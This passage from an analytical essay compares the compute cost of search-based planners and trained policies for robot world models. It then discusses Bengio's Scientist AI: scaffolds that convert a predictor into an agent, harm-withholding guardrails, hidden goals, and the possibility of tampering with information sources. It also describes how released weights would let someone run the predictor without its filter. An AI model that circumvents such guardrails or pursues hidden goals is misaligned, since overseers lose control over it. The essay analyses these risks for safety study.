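Whether GC-IDM is worth training depends on how often the agent will use it. In the two-room task, CEM spent about 10 seconds planning each episode, while GC-IDM spent less than a tenth of a second but first needed 20 minutes of training. GC-IDM therefore saves time overall after about 120 episodes. A robot that performs one task all day would pass that point quickly, but for a task that comes up twice a year, searching each time takes less time in total.

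Andy Jones measured the trade-off between training compute and search compute in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021). He trained programs modelled on AlphaZero to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board, on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9 cells. He varied both the training and the size of the tree search during play to find combinations that played equally well. With ten times the training compute, a program could play equally well using about one-fifteenth of the compute during play, until the search had shrunk to a single position.

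Suppose a program takes 10¹⁸ operations to train and 10¹² operations to choose a move. At Jones's exchange rate, a program trained with 10¹⁹ operations could play equally well with

10¹² / 15 ≈ 6.7 × 10¹⁰ operations per move

The extra training costs 9 × 10¹⁸ operations, and each move saves about 9.3 × 10¹¹. The investment pays off after

9 × 10¹⁸ / (9.3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 9.6 million moves

More search takes far less compute than more training if a program will play a single match, but more training would soon take less in total if the program plays against thousands of people every day.

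Jones's rate may not apply to robots with learned world models. His programs searched with the exact rules of Hex, so a larger search had no model errors to exploit. With an imperfect model, extra search can help much less or even hurt, so replacing it may take less additional training than in Hex. But training a robot may require new recordings that nobody has collected, in addition to compute.

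### What is lost when the search goes

A search compares the predicted consequences of actions at each decision, so a user can change what counts as a good consequence at any time. If somebody puts a laptop between the cup and the coaster, an engineer can add a penalty for every predicted state in which the cup comes near the laptop. CEM applies the penalty at the next decision, but this only helps if the world model predicts the cup's path correctly.

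GC-IDM accepts a new goal picture but has no input for the laptop rule, so it would propose whatever pushes the recordings contained for that start and goal. Changing its behaviour would require retraining the network on detours around laptops, either recorded or generated by a search.

Methods that keep some rollouts keep some of this flexibility. LeFlow could add the laptop cost when it ranks its 64 proposals, but if all of them pass through the laptop, it has no further rounds to find a detour. RP1 could receive the new cost through the value and its gradient, but its network was trained on one value function and might respond badly to another. Sommer and Schilling acknowledge that RP1, unlike CEM, needs retraining for each new world model and goal distance. Huang and colleagues note that LeFlow works only at a fixed short horizon.

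Changes in the surroundings raise a similar problem. Suppose someone replaces the cup with a heavier one, and engineers update the world model with a few new recordings. A search can use the better predictions immediately, but a trained policy still pushes as if the cup were light until somebody retrains it. If nobody updates the model, search doesn't help, because the planner is still comparing wrong predictions. A policy that observes the scene after every push may then work better than a slow search that observes it less often.

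Without search, an agent also can't spend longer on a harder decision. GC-IDM, for example, does the same small calculation every time. Planners that search can improve with more computation. CEM needed more than its default amount to get its best result on Push-T, and MuZero kept getting stronger at Go with up to 10 seconds per move.

The published tests barely measure these losses. Huang and colleagues trained LeFlow on 80 per cent of the recorded episodes and tested it on starts and goals from the rest. Its success rates hardly changed, but the rooms, objects and physics were the same as in training. GC-IDM shows the clearest sign of a limit: on Push-T, its success rate fell from 94 per cent for goals five steps away to 70 per cent for goals 50 steps away. Pushing the block that far takes a longer series of contacts, and a push in roughly the right direction is less likely to be a good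 first move.

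## Does the cost of planning hold anyone back?

The computation that planning requires has not so far stopped people from turning world models into agents. It does make some searches too slow for fast physical tasks, and it limits how many agents people can afford to run when each one searches with a large model.

The teams that built V-JEPA 2-AC and RoboJEPA ran their planners on real robot arms even though the planners were slow. *RoboJEPA* reports more than 50,000 test episodes of planning on real and simulated robots. A team that can't accept a slow search can train a policy instead. Slow planning therefore influences which kind of agent people build from a world model, but it doesn't stop them from building one.

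### How long can a decision wait?

V-JEPA 2-AC's search takes 16 seconds per movement on one consumer graphics card. The table shows how many searches of that length would fit into other decisions. The first deadline is the time a cup takes to fall 75 cm, and the rest are rough guesses:

| Decision | Deadline | 16-second searches that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Catch a cup falling off a table | 0.4 seconds | 0 |
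| Brake for a child in the road | 1 second | 0 |
| Answer a customer in a chat | 1 minute | 3 |
| Choose the next laboratory experiment | 1 day | 5,400 |
| Choose a long-term investment | 2 weeks | 75,600 |

If a robot arm using V-JEPA 2-AC started planning when a cup slipped, it would choose its first movement more than 15 seconds after the cup hit the floor. The same delay would be trivial when choosing an experiment or an investment. V-JEPA 2-AC can't make those choices because it only predicts what a camera will see, but a planner whose model could predict the results of experiments or investments would have plenty of time to search.

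For slow decisions, feedback can come too late for frequent replanning to make up for the model's errors. A robot arm can use the result of each movement to correct the next one, whereas an investor may wait years to find out that a forecast was wrong. A longer search also has more chances to find a plan that looks good only because the model is wrong about it.

For fast tasks, engineers can train a policy. GC-IDM's hundredfold speed-up comes from small simulated tasks, but if it carried over to V-JEPA 2-AC, a decision would take 0.16 seconds, and the arm could start moving before the cup landed. Engineers can also use a slow planner to decide where the cup should go and a fast policy to control the grip.

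### The price of one decision

The computing cost of a decision is

price = GPU-seconds × hourly rental price / 3,600

The table assumes $2.50 an hour for every GPU, the price used earlier for an H100. Actual prices depend on the chip and the provider, so only the rough size of these figures matters:

| World model, with CEM | GPU-seconds per search | Price |
|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 5 | 0.3 cents |
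| V-JEPA 2-AC | 16 | 1.1 cents |
| Cosmos | 240 | 17 cents |
| RoboJEPA, 1 billion parameters | 1,150 | 80 cents |

The last row is based on RoboJEPA's 204,800 predictions per search. One GPU makes 16 predictions in about 0.09 seconds, so a search takes 204,800 / 16 × 0.09 ≈ 1,150 GPU-seconds. Spreading the work over 256 GPUs shortens the wait but uses about the same total GPU time.

Moving one cup takes V-JEPA 2-AC 18 decisions at about a cent each, or about 20 cents in total. A person who earns $30 an hour and moves the cup in three seconds costs 2.5 cents. The arm costs less per hour than the person but more per cup because it is so slow.

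The number of agents that a given stock of chips can support depends on the model and the deadline. With 10,000 GPUs searching continuously, an operator could run 10,000 robot arms on V-JEPA 2-AC but only 39 on RoboJEPA. If each agent needed just one 16-second search a day, the same chips could serve 54 million agents. The compute needed for planning therefore limits a fleet of kitchen robots much more than agents that make a few important decisions.

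The price hardly matters for those important decisions either. A full day of searching on one GPU costs $60, much less than many laboratory experiments.

### Where cost does act as a brake

Longer tasks make the search slower and larger. Suppose each prediction covers a quarter of a second, as in V-JEPA 2-AC. A ten-minute chore then has 2,400 steps, and ten rounds of CEM over the whole chore require 24,000 predictions, one after another. At RoboJEPA's 0.09 seconds per step, one search takes 36 minutes, no matter how many GPUs the planner has.

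The planner also needs more candidates. If a plan needs ten separate choices to be right, and a random candidate gets each one right half the time, about one candidate in 1,000 works. With 20 such choices, about one in a million works. CEM improves on random sampling, but only if some early candidates are better than others. Predicting in longer steps, or ending the rollout with a value estimate, avoids much of this computation but requires training an extra network.

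Searching with a smaller model takes less compute, but the model may lack the abilities that would make the agent worth running. Only the larger RoboJEPA models could push objects or reliably hold on to them. A trained policy avoids the search but needs further training and data.

For robots, recorded actions are probably the tighter limit. *RoboJEPA* describes good interaction data as scarce and costly to collect. Two public collections, AgiBot World and Open-X Embodiment, supply 81 per cent of its 6,692 hours of actions, and another 482 hours come from a simulator. If one person earning $30 an hour had supervised each of the 6,210 real hours, the wages would come to about $186,000. That is slightly more than the estimated $165,000 for the longest training run, and it excludes the cost of the robots and failed recordings. Extra GPUs don't speed up recording, because a robot takes an hour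 to record an hour of actions.

This shortage affects software agents much less. A program can click through web pages continuously and record every result, as one did to collect training data for Dreamer-7B.

### Scientist AI: a predictor that should stay one

Cost doesn't stop people from attaching planners to predictors, so anyone who wants a predictor to remain a predictor needs other safeguards. Scientist AI, which Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025, is the most detailed plan of this kind. It has a world model that generates theories to explain the data, and an inference machine that uses those theories to estimate the probability of an answer to a question.

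"Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks: Can Scientist AI Offer a Safer Path?" divides agency into three "pillars": intelligence, the ability to act in the world (affordances), and goal-directedness (preferring some outcomes to others). It argues that a system needs all three to pose the dangers it describes. Scientist AI would have great intelligence, no goals, and no way to act except by reporting probabilities.

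Several design choices are meant to keep it that way:

- The system has no memory between questions, so it can't pursue a plan from one to the next.
- Training uses a fixed set of data and never rewards an answer for what happens after someone reads it.
- Each question has a single correct probability, given the data and the prior assumptions, which leaves no room to pick an answer for its effects. A real network would only approximate this probability.
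- Users can ask what would happen if nobody ever saw the answer, which removes the incentive to make a self-fulfilling prediction.

None of this prevents the conversion that Bengio and colleagues warn about, in which a separate program keeps asking how to reach a goal, carries out the answers and reports back what happened. That program supplies the objective, the choice of actions and the loop. It could choose the action a that maximizes

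Q(goal reached | history, do(a))

where Q is the predictor's estimate and do(a) means that the program takes the action, as in the two-box example.

The computing cost would be small. If the program considers 100 actions, it needs 201 estimates: 100 of success, 100 of harm, and one of the harm that would occur anyway. If each estimate takes ten seconds on one GPU, the decision costs about $1.40, and running the estimates in parallel on 201 GPUs takes ten seconds.

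Bengio and colleagues accept some such uses. They want Scientist AI to check the actions that other agents propose, and they suggest that a Scientist AI turned into an agent, with its guardrails in place, would be a good starting point for a safer general agent. *AI Safety*, a paper from September 2026, describes the same division of labour. It places the agency in an external scaffold, the surrounding program, which receives the goal and proposes an action such as installing a software patch. The predictor estimates the consequences, and explicit safety rules determine whether the action goes ahead.

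LawZero, a nonprofit with Bengio as its scientific director, develops the system. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives an example of how the guardrail would work. A user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin, and the predictor estimates a 55 per cent chance that they would. Before releasing that number, the scaffold gets an estimate of how likely the release is to cause harm. That estimate is 30 per cent, so the scaffold returns "noprediction" instead.

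The rule compares the risk with what it would be if the system stayed silent:

excess risk = log-odds(harm if released) − log-odds(harm if withheld)

If the risk without an answer were 1 per cent, the excess would be ln(0.30/0.70) − ln(0.01/0.99) ≈ 3.7. With a threshold of 1, the scaffold would withhold the answer. This protection works only if the predictor detects the harm and the operator leaves the check on.

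### When does a classifier become a player?

Bengio and colleagues call a chess program goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. They say an ordinary classifier is not goal-directed, because its training only rewards it for matching observations. Critics reply that the two may differ only in how their outputs are labeled. A network that rates chess moves by quality is a classifier, but the same network is a chess player if someone calls its outputs "moves" and plays the highest-rated one.

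The language model that Schultz and colleagues trained on chess records supports the critics' view. Even without search, its estimates of each move's chance of winning made it stronger than almost any human player. Choosing moves from those estimates took almost no extra computing.

In LawZero's *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) repeat the contrast between a chess engine and a classifier, but they accept that a scaffold can easily give goals even to a language model trained only to predict text.

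Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) gave a more technical answer in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, based on how the predictor learns rather than what people call its outputs. Suppose two predictors are equally accurate, but publishing one's forecasts would lead to outcome A and publishing the other's would lead to outcome B. Training must not favour either predictor because of that difference, a requirement the paper calls consequence-invariance.

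Under further assumptions, it proves a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error, before training has favoured any of them, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. To use invented numbers, if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. The paper argues that R and C should be small, because serious harm would require many coordinated false answers and training provides no signal that rewards them. It leaves measuring R and C on a working system to later research.

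The argument addresses hidden goals inside the predictor, but not the critics' point about converting a predictor into an agent. A chess classifier that learned only from a fixed set of rated moves could satisfy consequence-invariance and still play well once someone connected it to a board. Bengio and colleagues say that their guarantees don't rule out using their system inside an agent, and that the safety of agents built on it is outside the paper's scope. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) adds that such agentic extensions are part of LawZero's current research.

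Critics also warn that people could build an agent by accident. If a company automatically follows a predictor's recommendations, the two together act on the world. Defenders answer that agency is a matter of degree, and that a system trained for years to raise a company's share price is much more likely to pursue outcomes of its own than one trained to explain old records. They also think it matters that people can choose not to add the scaffold.

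Both sides have a point, because they are mostly answering different questions. Training without rewards for consequences plausibly makes hidden goals less likely, but it doesn't make a deliberate conversion any harder.

### Would people choose the agent anyway?

The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that systems limited to giving answers will lose out to systems that act. His economic argument is that a tool has to wait for a person to approve and carry out each step, while an agent can act immediately. He also argued that agents will become better predictors, because they can choose which data to collect, computations to run and outside tools to use.

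The prices above support the economic argument in some cases. If a person earning $30 an hour spends one minute checking each action, the check costs 50 cents, about 45 times as much as a V-JEPA 2-AC search. An operator who wants to save money would remove the person before shortening the search. But RoboJEPA's search costs more than the check, and a careful operator would keep the check wherever a single mistake costs far more than 50 cents.

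The evidence for better prediction is mixed. PlaNet had to collect its own data for some tasks, whereas Dreamer 4 found diamonds in Minecraft, though rarely, after training only on other people's recordings. Bengio and colleagues cite protein-structure prediction as an example of major scientific progress without an agent.

They also propose a way for Scientist AI to help choose experiments without carrying them out. It would favour experiments with a high expected information gain:

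gain = uncertainty about the theories now − expected uncertainty after the result

Suppose two theories are equally likely. If both predict that a liquid will turn blue, the experiment gives no information about which is correct. If one predicts blue and the other red, the result settles the question and gives one bit of information. People would then run the experiment and add the result to the data.

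This research cycle already has much of the structure of an agent, with information gain as the objective and people carrying out the actions. Bengio and colleagues recognize that such a system might favour tampering with the source of its information, and would exclude tampering from the experiments the system may consider. Having people carry out the actions is a real check, but it also creates the delay that Branwen expects competitors to remove.

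### What published weights change

The cost of a conversion also depends on what earlier builders have released. *RoboJEPA* released every trained model, along with the code for training them and running them on a robot. The next builder doesn't have to repeat a training run that cost an estimated $165,000, collect thousands of hours of recordings or work out how to connect the planner to an arm. That builder needs only a robot, suitable cameras, pictures of the goals and enough GPUs for the search.

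Even with free weights, a decision with the billion-parameter model still costs about 80 cents at the assumed rental price. But free weights let other people work on reducing that cost. Yu and Ye, Sommer and Schilling, and Huang and colleagues all built new cost functions or planners for LeWorldModel in the year it appeared, and some of these planners were more than ten times faster than CEM. Open releases also help researchers find faults. For example, Terver and colleagues fixed the rollout loss in V-JEPA 2-AC's published code.

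Publishing the weights of a system like Scientist AI would remove one of its main safeguards, restricted access. Fornasiere and colleagues say that access will have to be restricted and regulated. They suggest that a public version should accept only factual questions and refuse questions about what an agent would do, such as how an expert chemist would make a drug. Operators can enforce these rules while the model runs on their own computers. But someone with a copy of the weights could run the predictor without the filter and guardrail, which are separate from it, and write a scaffold that sends it any question.
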